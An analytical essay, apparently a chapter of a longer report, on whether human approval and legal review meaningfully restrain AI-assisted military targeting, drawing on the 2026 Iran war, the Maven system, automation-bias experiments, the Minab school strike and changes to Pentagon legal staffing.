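The Pentagon's main answer to worries about AI in targeting is that a person makes the decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A commander can show restraint by refusing a strike or sending it back for more checks, but needs enough time and information to find out what is wrong with the proposal, and the willingness to say no.

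### What leaders owe in law

The officer who approves a strike is personally responsible for taking the precautions required by Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Article 87 also requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report violations by their forces, and to make sure their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, superiors share responsibility for a subordinate's violation if they knew about it, or should have concluded as much from the information they had, and did not take every feasible step within their power to prevent or punish it.

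The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes some of these failures criminal. Under Article 28, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them to prosecutors. Civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the statute. Ukraine became a party in January 2025.

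In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, and held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure to prevent or punish crimes by his troops. A commander who had set up a sensible review process would therefore have a good defence if it failed to stop an unlawful strike.

The rules on command responsibility are better suited to deliberate killings than to mistakes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime. An analyst who honestly passes on a bad recommendation usually hasn't, and software can't. If a strike kills many civilians because each person in the chain trusted the step before, nobody may be criminally responsible.

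The case against a commander gets stronger when errors repeat. If a commander leaves the review unchanged after audits find that one recommendation in ten is wrong, those findings are the kind of information Article 86 describes. A commander who cares mainly about personal liability might prefer not to order audits. The "should have known" test in the Rome Statute is meant to keep such a commander from pleading ignorance.

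### How approval rises with expected deaths

US staff estimate collateral damage in five levels, set out in a 2012 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. They start by checking whether anything civilian lies within reach of the weapon's effects. If something does, they look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of attack that would spare it. They don't estimate deaths until the fifth level, when they use the type and size of the buildings and the number of people usually inside at that hour. A field commander can approve a strike below the civilian-casualty threshold but has to send anything above it up the chain of command.

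Governments change these thresholds from war to war. The threshold in Iraq in 2003 was reportedly 30 expected deaths. USA Today reported in 2016 that the rules for strikes on Islamic State allowed up to ten in some areas.

Referring a strike decision to a more senior commander slows it down and brings in someone with more to lose politically and less attachment to the target. It also gives the staff a reason to keep the estimate of civilian harm low. They may do that by attacking an office at night, which protects civilians, or merely by assuming that a family has left. An approver who sees only the final number cannot tell which they did.

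A bigger weakness is that the estimate depends on the target file being correct. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the expected number of civilian deaths may be zero, and a junior commander may be able to approve the strike, because thresholds limit only the harm that planners foresee.

Like the thresholds in Gaza, a commander's approvals limit civilian deaths in each strike but not the total. Sullivan (2026) observes in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that the law also assesses proportionality strike by strike. Each lawful target that software adds is therefore another occasion on which the law may permit some civilian deaths.

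British doctrine gives the commander a policy adviser as well as a legal adviser. War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, explains that the legal adviser considers whether British forces could lawfully strike, while the policy adviser considers whether they should. It gives the example of an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. The strike would be lawful, but he is in secret talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. He is also about to move to an unknown location. Holding fire would be discretionary restraint, and it depends on the approver knowing about the talks. Software that ranked targets by military value would probably put him near the top.

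### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Designers must build both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

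According to Garamone (2023) in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* adds that senior officials must review the weapon before development and deployment unless it is exempt.

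The directive doesn't specify how much judgement is "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department used autonomous capabilities. That description is loose, because a gun like Phalanx can fire without anyone approving the shot.

These rules largely don't cover targeting software. CSIS points out that people still read the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as referring to the drone or the missile. A system that nominates targets for a person to approve doesn't meet that definition, however quickly the person approves them.

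On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. The 2023 version was still in effect in May, and in late July Just Security described the update as pending.

### A thousand targets a day

The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, tested human approval of strikes at a speed no earlier US campaign had reached. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 drone-footage project and was built by the data company Palantir under a $1.3 billion contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how it works. Maven combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, then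 classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. Claude, the language model inside it, ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

That last function directly affects the commander's review. As with the legal reviews in Gaza, a justification on file is not evidence that a lawyer has looked for reasons against the strike.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a March demonstration that staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. Maven puts the work in a single workflow. The same month, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a more permanent place in the budget.

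The figure of 1,000 targets a day appears in several forms, and they do not mean the same thing:

- Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day.
- Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time.
- General Michael Kurilla, who ran US Central Command until 2025, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that it had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours".

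The first is about nominations, the second about strikes on one day and the third about capacity. Shoker and Dorsey also report that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day, which is a third of the headline rate.

War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This would be right if one person made the decisions one after another without sleeping. A headquarters can share them out, so the better measure is how many reviewers it needs:

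| Reviews a day | Time for each | Hours of work | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 24 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |
| 342 | 30 minutes | 171 | 15 |

At 30 minutes per target, one person would need almost three weeks without a break to review the targets for a day of 1,000 strikes. A force that can launch that many strikes can find the 42 reviewers needed to keep up, or 126 if each target needs an imagery analyst, an intelligence officer and a lawyer. The reviewers would need training and access to secret files, and half an hour would be too long for some targets, but planners can review a fixed site such as a naval base weeks before a war. Careful review may therefore have been possible in Iran, but it would have taken a staff of dozens, and no single commander could have done it.

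The top commander mostly approves other people's work. Whether that approval restrains strikes depends on how carefully those people reviewed them. Officers described 20-second reviews in Gaza, but the Pentagon has not published comparable figures for Iran.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

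### Do people overrule the machine?

More time helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested that willingness in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. More than 500 people, some in a laboratory and the rest online, played the operator of an armed drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians and the aftermath of a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its marking, and the participant had to identify it as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its assessment, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

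The robot's advice was random, yet participants reversed themselves in most cases when it disagreed with them, about two-thirds of the time in the larger online experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first answers to about 50 percent on their final ones. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and a more humanlike robot gained only slightly more trust.

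These participants were not soldiers, and they could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. An officer who can look at the photograph again and consult a lawyer may be harder to sway. But the officer also has less reason to doubt the AI's advice, because the military chose the system and it is usually right.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory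 course could make officers defer to AI more than they would with no training.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita published later in 2024 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In 2003 Patriot units in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The paper attributes part of the difference in risk between the two systems to how each service trains its crews and divides work between people and the machine. Training and procedure can therefore change how far crews defer to the machine, which the laboratory experiments couldn't show.

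People can also go wrong by ignoring accurate software. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is hard to train reviewers not to defer to software. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A reviewer working alone correctly judges 70 percent of the sound targets and 70 percent of the wrong ones, and so would catch 35 of the 50 errors. If the reviewer then drops two-thirds of those objections because the software disagrees, as in the online experiment, the reviewer catches only about 12 errors and approves the other 38.

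But the same reviewer would also object to 285 of the 950 sound targets, so only about one objection in nine would be right. A commander who sees those results has a military reason to tell reviewers to stop objecting, and a sensible reviewer will lose confidence anyway. Giving reviewers evidence that the software did not have, such as a photograph taken this week, helps because it makes their objections more likely to be right. Urging them to be more sceptical doesn't solve the problem.

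### What leaders reward

A reviewer also needs to believe that superiors want objections. In 2026 the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy described AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins". As Sullivan quotes it, the strategy tells officials to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what their users intend. Officials must also consider a "resourcing adjustment" for military exercises that fail to "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities", so a unit that leaves AI out may lose money.

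The strategy is about acquiring and using AI, and those passages contain no instruction for commanders to approve strikes sooner, but it affects restraint indirectly. It calls for a "wartime approach to blockers", and an officer who wants to keep a tool out of a headquarters until someone has measured its error rate is now a source of delay. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues that the usual checks on new technology are weak in armed forces because taxpayers and foreign civilians bear most of the consequences of failure and secrecy hides much of the evidence.

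A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 applies similar thinking to defences against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and any rejected request needs a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is reasonable for drone defence, because people can die while a commander waits. If a headquarters applied the same rule to strikes on people, busy staff would notice that refusing took more effort than approving.

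War on the Rocks is more optimistic about commanders' motives. It argues that they have good reason to want good safeguards, because a wrong decision could end their career or even put them in prison. That incentive depends on someone finding the mistake and treating it as serious. The law rarely makes an honest mistake a crime, so the penalty comes mostly from superiors, who in this case had been asking for lethality rather than caution. Hegseth has scoffed at "stupid rules of engagement" and made "maximum lethality" a priority, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* recounts. His department also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

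The Pentagon has a serious case for speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Kurilla recalled that the difficulty of gathering and analysing data limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. Slow approval can also let a missile launcher escape and fire. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson accepts that the advantage is shifting towards whoever can decide faster without losing control.

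AI could also speed up the checks. The Pentagon says its civilian-protection centre developed a map layer for Maven showing the civilian environment, along with an AI assistant. In an Army exercise, these reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent. At that rate, a half-hour check would take 54 seconds, and the conflict between tempo and review would largely disappear. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that a faster check is not necessarily a better one. They add that such tools could increase the Pentagon's legal obligations, because the law may expect an attacker to take a further precaution when technology makes it feasible.

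War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a permanent critic that tests each proposed target against legal, ethical and strategic objections. This would give reviewers a reason to object that doesn't depend on their own nerve. But the critic would need separate information, because if it used the same file as the system that proposed the target, it would probably miss the same error.

A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". This is legally correct, but a person can be responsible for a strike without having had a fair chance to stop it.

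### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the compound. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall had separated the school from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media.

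President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. In March the New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake while attacking the base. Sources briefed on the early findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated to show the school. The Pentagon had still not released the results of its investigation in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

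The number of dead is disputed, and many of the figures come from Iranian officials or media:

| Reported toll | Source |
|---|---|
| At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 | UN and Iranian officials, in Military Times |
| At least 168 children | Iranian state media, in Lyngaas |
| At least 175 people, mostly children | Common Dreams |
| More than 150 people | A UN-backed mission, in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* |

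Reports give 168 both as the total number of people killed and as the number of children killed, so at least one of those reports is probably wrong. All of them put the death toll from the strike at more than 150.

The UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

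Nothing published shows that AI chose the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame because they had fed Maven outdated data. If they are right, Maven repeated an error that was already in its data. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, but that figure has little bearing on a building that was already mislabeled in a database.

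AI could have contributed less directly if staff checked less because they expected the software to flag old data, or because the software helped set a pace that left no time for checking. Showing this would require records of what each reviewer saw, how long they looked and what they assumed somebody else had done. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved.

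A commander's final approval was a poor safeguard against this mistake. If the file described a military building and no civilians, a commander who read it carefully would have found nothing to object to, and the casualty estimate would not have sent the decision to a more senior commander. The wall was visible in satellite images and the school had an online presence, so a reviewer with half an hour and an instruction to look outside the file could probably have found the mistake. The building had been there for years, so someone could have done that check long before the war began.

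## What can legal review stop?

Additional Protocol I gives lawyers two chances to prevent a strike like the one on the school at Minab. Article 36 requires a state to check whether it could lawfully use a new weapon before adopting it. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, who can then ask them about a particular target. But the weapons review takes place before the target file exists, and the adviser who sees the file rarely has time to investigate the software behind it.

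### Reviewing a weapon before its first use

Article 36 applies to any new weapon, means or method of warfare, which roughly covers the weapon itself, the equipment that goes with it and how a force uses them. A state that develops or buys one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The answer is easy when a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with lasers designed to blind people. Otherwise reviewers consider whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that nobody can limit effects they cannot predict. On its reading, attacking with a weapon whose effects are unpredictable breaks the law even if the attack happens to hurt no civilians.

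The treaty leaves each state to choose its reviewers and does not require it to publish their findings. The United States, which is not a party, reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers in the service buying the weapon usually conduct the review, and they rely on engineers for test results. Outsiders seldom see these reviews, so it is hard to know how often one has stopped a weapon.

An ICRC commentary on the treaty explains that reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. Otherwise no rifle would pass, since a soldier could use it to commit murder. But the normal use of targeting software includes a person checking its output. If reviewers assume that an officer will spend half an hour on each target and the officer spends 20 seconds, they have approved a different process from the one in use.

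### Is targeting software a weapon?

A drone that selects and attacks targets is plainly a weapon. A state could reasonably compare software that produces a list of addresses to a map or a pair of binoculars, because the software hurts nobody until someone acts on the list. If everything that helps an attack counted as a weapon, legal review would have to cover weather forecasts too.

The case for including the software relies mostly on the word "method". A headquarters that starts using software to pick thousands of people for attack has changed how it fights, even if it drops the same bombs. Human Rights Watch writes of AI-enabled methods of warfare and considers the duty to review them an important way to find out how they behave. It warns against regulating AI as if it were a single weapon, because military AI usually consists of several connected systems. Lawyers who examined only the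 language model inside Maven would learn little about what happens when it ranks targets that another program has misidentified.

Legal review could sensibly cover any software that people use to decide whom or what to attack, or to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. Human Rights Watch is most concerned about roughly these uses. Such a rule would cover Lavender but not weather forecasting software. A state that denies that Article 36 requires these reviews could still adopt them as policy. It would need much of the same information anyway, because an attacker who relies on software to verify targets needs a reason to trust it.

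### Software that changes after approval

Some software can learn during use and alter its own program. Lundgren and Wood think such a system almost certainly could not go through the testing a military needs before fielding a weapon. A strict reviewer would therefore reject it.

More ordinary changes are harder to deal with. A supplier replaces the language model with a newer one, engineers retrain the image recognition, or a unit moves the system from a desert to a city. The existing approval was given for an earlier version or a different place. Human Rights Watch notes that engineers have trouble proving mathematically how these systems will behave, so they rely on simulations and trials, which show only part of that behavior. Test data from one war may also be poorly suited to another.

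Commanders can change a system's effects without changing its software. If a headquarters lowers the cut-off score on a list like Lavender's, lawyers who reviewed only the code will not notice. If they approved the software only for use above a stated score, the headquarters needs their approval again to go below it, but this safeguard depends on someone reporting the change.

Reviewing every update as a new weapon would overwhelm the lawyers. They could instead specify in advance which changes need fresh approval, such as a new model, a new theatre of war or a lower cut-off. This would work best if the system recorded its settings automatically, so that the lawyers did not have to rely on units to report them.

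### Rewards the reviewers don't see

Lawyers could examine a Ukrainian FPV drone, its camera and its warhead and find nothing unlawful. The points that a crew earns for a hit are not part of the drone, and officials can change the values after the review. A review of Gospel or Lavender would not ordinarily cover the days off that the most productive targeting teams reportedly received, either. Lawyers normally use the term "method of warfare" for ways of fighting, such as starving civilians, and not for how an army distributes leave or equipment. One could argue that a reward scheme also qualifies if it changes how troops attack, but this stretches the term.

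Legal reviewers can examine and limit some incentives. They can ask to see a machine's reward function and how bad its engineers decided a false alarm is compared with a missed launcher, since both are part of the product. They can also make approval conditional on a minimum time for checking each target, or on a log of rejected recommendations. A commander who later rewards speed at the expense of checking would then be breaking the terms of the approval.

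Legal reviewers are also under pressure. Human Rights Watch worries that militaries are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, leaving lawyers without enough information. A lawyer who asks for another three months of trials delays a product that the military wants and the supplier is waiting to sell.

### A lawyer follows a planned strike

Article 82 requires legal advisers to be available "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level", but it defines neither phrase. The ICRC considers the duty customary law. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, by Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, describes how the practice developed. In Vietnam, US commanders locked lawyers out of the rooms where they chose air targets. After an Army investigation blamed the My Lai massacre partly on poor training in the law of war, the Pentagon set up a programme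 that brought lawyers closer to operations. Lawyers first vetted air targets systematically in the Gulf War of 1990–91.

*Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (Huntley, 2022) explains what a US military lawyer, usually called a JAG (judge advocate general), does in targeting. Huntley advised special operations task forces for the Navy in US Central Command's region between 2006 and 2016.

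Suppose staff want to bomb a warehouse because they believe it holds rockets. A lawyer joins planners, intelligence analysts and weapons specialists on a targeting board weeks or months before any strike. The board first asks whether destroying the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives. The lawyer then asks the analysts when they collected the information, how reliable its source is and what connects the building to the enemy. Huntley found that asking people to explain their reasoning with "specific and articulable facts" exposed gaps in the intelligence. If the latest photograph is eight months old, the board has time to order another.

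Next the lawyer works with the specialists who choose the bomb and estimate the damage. Another weapon might destroy the rockets with less harm to the neighbours, or a further precaution might be feasible. The lawyer also needs to know the weaknesses of the estimate. Huntley warns that the method is not designed to account for civilians who happen to be passing or for secondary explosions, and a warehouse full of rockets may well explode. The lawyer can then tell the commander that the real toll may be higher than the estimate.

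The lawyer does not approve the target and cannot veto it. The commander decides and is responsible for the decision, under the duties that Additional Protocol I places on commanders. Huntley says that having a lawyer present does not ensure that a strike is lawful.

### The same lawyer with minutes to spare

Now suppose a car is driving towards a US position. The strike cell, a team that works around the clock on unplanned targets, includes most of the same kinds of specialist, but the lawyer can no longer send them to get another photograph.

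Huntley would not accept the car's direction as proof that its occupants planned an attack. He would want to know whether anyone had intercepted communications in which they discussed one, whether the car had come from a known bomb factory or whether it had carried fighters before. If nobody knows, the lawyer can advise that the evidence does not show hostile intent, but the commander can still order the strike.

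The checks are looser when US troops say they are acting in self-defence. Staff often don't have to produce a formal damage estimate, and the highest-ranking person on the ground may be able to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. The lawyer follows the strike from the operations centre. The rules on proportionality and precautions still apply, but with much less paperwork. This gives a unit that wants to strike a reason to call it self-defence. Huntley cites an accusation in the New York Times that some special operations personnel used the self-defence label to avoid the normal process. He also argues that a large number of such strikes is not suspicious in itself, because an enemy without bases or uniforms leaves few targets for planned strikes.

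Quick decisions are common. Jones reports that about 85 percent of targets in the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, were dynamic. At one task force in Baghdad, the lawyers, air controllers and others who had to clear a strike each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When every paddle was green, the commander authorised the attack. An official who worked there said this sometimes took seconds.

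Both versions of the job depend on what the staff tell the lawyer. If a lawyer reviewing the Minab target had asked only whether a naval base was a lawful target, the correct answer would have been yes. Huntley's routine question about the age of the information might have exposed the mistake. The Pentagon has not said whether anyone asked it.

AI makes that kind of questioning harder. Huntley could turn to an analyst and ask why she thought a man was a fighter. If software nominated the man, the analyst may know only that his score was high. Human Rights Watch lists several reasons she may be unable to find out more, including classified data, a supplier's trade secrets and the number of separate components that contributed to the result. A fluent justification from the software doesn't help much, since AI can supply one for almost any target. The lawyer needs the underlying records and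 someone who can explain them.

### Do lawyers restrain commanders or reassure them?

Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel, mainly to understand the US and Israeli armed forces. He found that lawyers have more influence than their formal role suggests. Commanders often ask lawyers whether they can "go ahead", as if lawyers could grant permission. One senior US Air Force lawyer felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came to him for moral absolution. Another said his support was a vital part of getting people to kill on behalf of the state.

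This influence can lead to more strikes as well as fewer. After Vietnam, many US officers blamed the law of war for their defeat. Military lawyers replied that politicians had imposed many of the restrictions, and told commanders that attacks they had assumed were illegal were allowed. Jones, in *In good faith*, describes a strike in which the final approval was "No legal objection". He concludes that lawyers both constrain and enable violence, and that it is a mistake to assume they always interpret the law in the way that best protects civilians.

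Military lawyers see their work differently. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and lawyer, says their job is to keep commanders' decisions within the law. On this view, telling a commander that a strike is lawful is as much part of the job as objecting to an unlawful one. Huntley thinks that more lawyers, with better training in the law of war, helped the US military obey it.

The two accounts are compatible. A lawyer who clears a lawful strike has enabled it, and a critic can object to that only by disputing the law or the lawyer's reading of it. The more serious danger is that a commander treats "no legal objection" as an answer to the separate question of whether to strike. Legal advice mainly protects the restraint that the law requires, so if the lawyer's approval settles the matter, no one argues for holding back when a strike is lawful.

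Interviews can't establish how many strikes lawyers prevented, because an analyst who drops a weak target expecting the lawyer to reject it leaves no refusal to count. Jones believes armed forces have absorbed legal principles into their routines in this way. He also documents a case in Afghanistan in which a lawyer made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded the advice, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians.

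Lawyers also have incentives. Many told Jones that they had to fit in with commanders and staff, and that their access depended on it. In the Gulf War, a prominent Air Force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell over a personality clash. One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies for a bad incentive is to separate the work, which here means having someone who gains nothing from strikes check them. That remedy fails if the lawyer has to stay popular with the people who want the strike.

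### What has happened to the Pentagon's lawyers?

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Joe Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy lost its top lawyer the same year. Hegseth called the two generals "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". The Independent's *Hegseth gets the JAGs off his back ahead of push into cities*, which draws on CNN's reporting, says Berger had questioned whether it was legal to use the Texas National Guard for immigration enforcement and to dismiss government staff en masse. Neither dispute concerned targeting, but a defence official said the firings put every military lawyer on notice.

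Hegseth's own complaint does concern the use of force. He has written that a lawyer in Iraq told his unit not to fire at a man with a rocket-propelled grenade launcher unless he was pointing it at them and meant to shoot. If the man was clearly an enemy fighter, the law of war did not require the unit to wait. Hegseth may therefore have been objecting to rules of engagement that were stricter than the law. Commanders and politicians impose those rules, and lawyers explain them.

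In March 2026, shortly after the Iran war began, Hegseth ordered what he called a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the services' legal offices. According to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*, he said the offices had become bloated and duplicated one another's work, which pulled lawyers away from advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count". The Czech site natoaktual.cz, citing Military.com, reports that the review covers advice on operations and rules of engagement, and considers whether civilians should take over some of the uniformed lawyers' roles.

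Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) reports that on 8 May Hegseth began a second initiative, a permanent panel under the department's general counsel to examine the whole military legal system. The panel reports to him. The year before, he had disbanded an independent panel of 13 experts that reported to Congress. Hegseth said the new panel would deliver reliable advice and better investigations "so that commanders can lead decisively". A National Guard lawyer agreed that parts of the system need reform, such as the boards that take up to two years to correct military records. Lepper said that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers get in the way of quick decisions in battle.

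Hegseth's stated aim is sensible. At the air operations centre in Qatar, the military moved the lawyers' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so that the lawyers were never more than a few minutes away. But the department has also authorised about 600 lawyers to act as immigration judges since September 2025, and others began working as prosecutors in civilian courts in January 2026 (Military Times, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, 2026). It is unclear how many of the 600 served, or how many would otherwise have advised on strikes. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked Congress's auditors to report on the reassignments by April 2027.

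Experienced people are leaving too. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. He told Rutledge that his reasons were personal (*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*), and the chairman praised his service.

The department has also cut the staff who investigate harm to civilians after a strike. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* cites an unnamed official who said that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that 15 attacks carried out in Yemen in 2025 were still under review. In May Admiral Cooper told senators that his command had one active civilian-casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions in the Iran war. In the earlier model of a drone operator, having fewer investigators makes discovery less likely, which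 weakens the penalty for a wrongful strike.

There is no public evidence that these changes caused any particular unlawful attack. The dismissals could still affect targeting advice, because a lawyer who has watched superiors lose their jobs for raising objections has a reason to keep quiet about a doubtful target.

### Proof before use

Shoker and Dorsey propose that states prove a targeting process lawful before using it. This would reverse the current burden of proof, under which critics have to show that a system has caused harm, usually without access to its records. Independent auditors would examine the system's technical performance and how staff behave when they use it under pressure. The state would publish enough for outsiders to judge the result.

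Such a test might run a headquarters through a realistic exercise at full speed, with errors planted in some of the target files. One file might describe a school as a barracks. The testers would record how many errors the staff caught, how long they took and how often they withdrew a correct objection because of the software's output.

Shoker and Dorsey do not discuss what their proposal would cost. Even the technical part could be expensive. If testers check 300 randomly chosen recommendations and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, since

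0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent, reviewers need to check about 300 recommendations and find no mistakes. If they find one mistake, they need about 475. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 without a mistake. For each recommendation, somebody also has to establish independently what the building contained or who the person was. If the system operates in four settings and receives a new model every three months, testing each model in each setting requires 4,800 checks a year even for the 1 percent standard. At 1,000 targets a day, a 1 percent error rate would still produce ten wrong targets daily.

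Delay may also lead to more deaths if the software is better than what it replaces. Whether it does depends on the number of strikes, as in the earlier comparison of analysts with and without AI. Suppose that staff attack 20 targets a day and are wrong about 10 percent of them, and that the software would halve the error rate. If the pace would stay the same with the software, a 90-day delay for testing results in 90 wrong strikes that the software would have prevented. If the pace would rise tenfold, the same delay prevents a net 720 wrong strikes. But the military would also give up many correct strikes, which could matter a great deal to an army under attack. A test therefore has to cover the planned pace of strikes as well as the software's accuracy.

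Another objection is that publishing a system's weaknesses would help the enemy exploit them, although auditors with security clearance could see what the public cannot. An enemy may also field its own system without waiting for proof. The law also sets no pass mark, and the existing human process has never had to meet one. It would be fairer to test staff with and without the software on the same cases, and to require that the software make the whole process no worse for civilians.

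Human Rights Watch goes further than Shoker and Dorsey. It calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have put safeguards in place. This would stop helpful uses as well as dangerous ones. A narrower rule could require proof before AI is used to target people in their homes, where a mistake can kill a family and there is often time to check. It could leave missile defence, where waiting may be fatal, to the ordinary weapons review.

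In November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The instrument would probably not cover software that only advises. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference gave no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

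## Can militaries reward restraint?

An officer who turns down a strike often never learns whether that was right. If the target was a truck carrying a rocket launcher, a later attack may reveal the mistake, but if the truck was carrying fuel, nothing happens to show that the officer was right. Superiors therefore notice bad refusals more readily than good ones. To reward restraint, an army has to make good refusals visible and stop its troops from faking them.

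### What could an army count?

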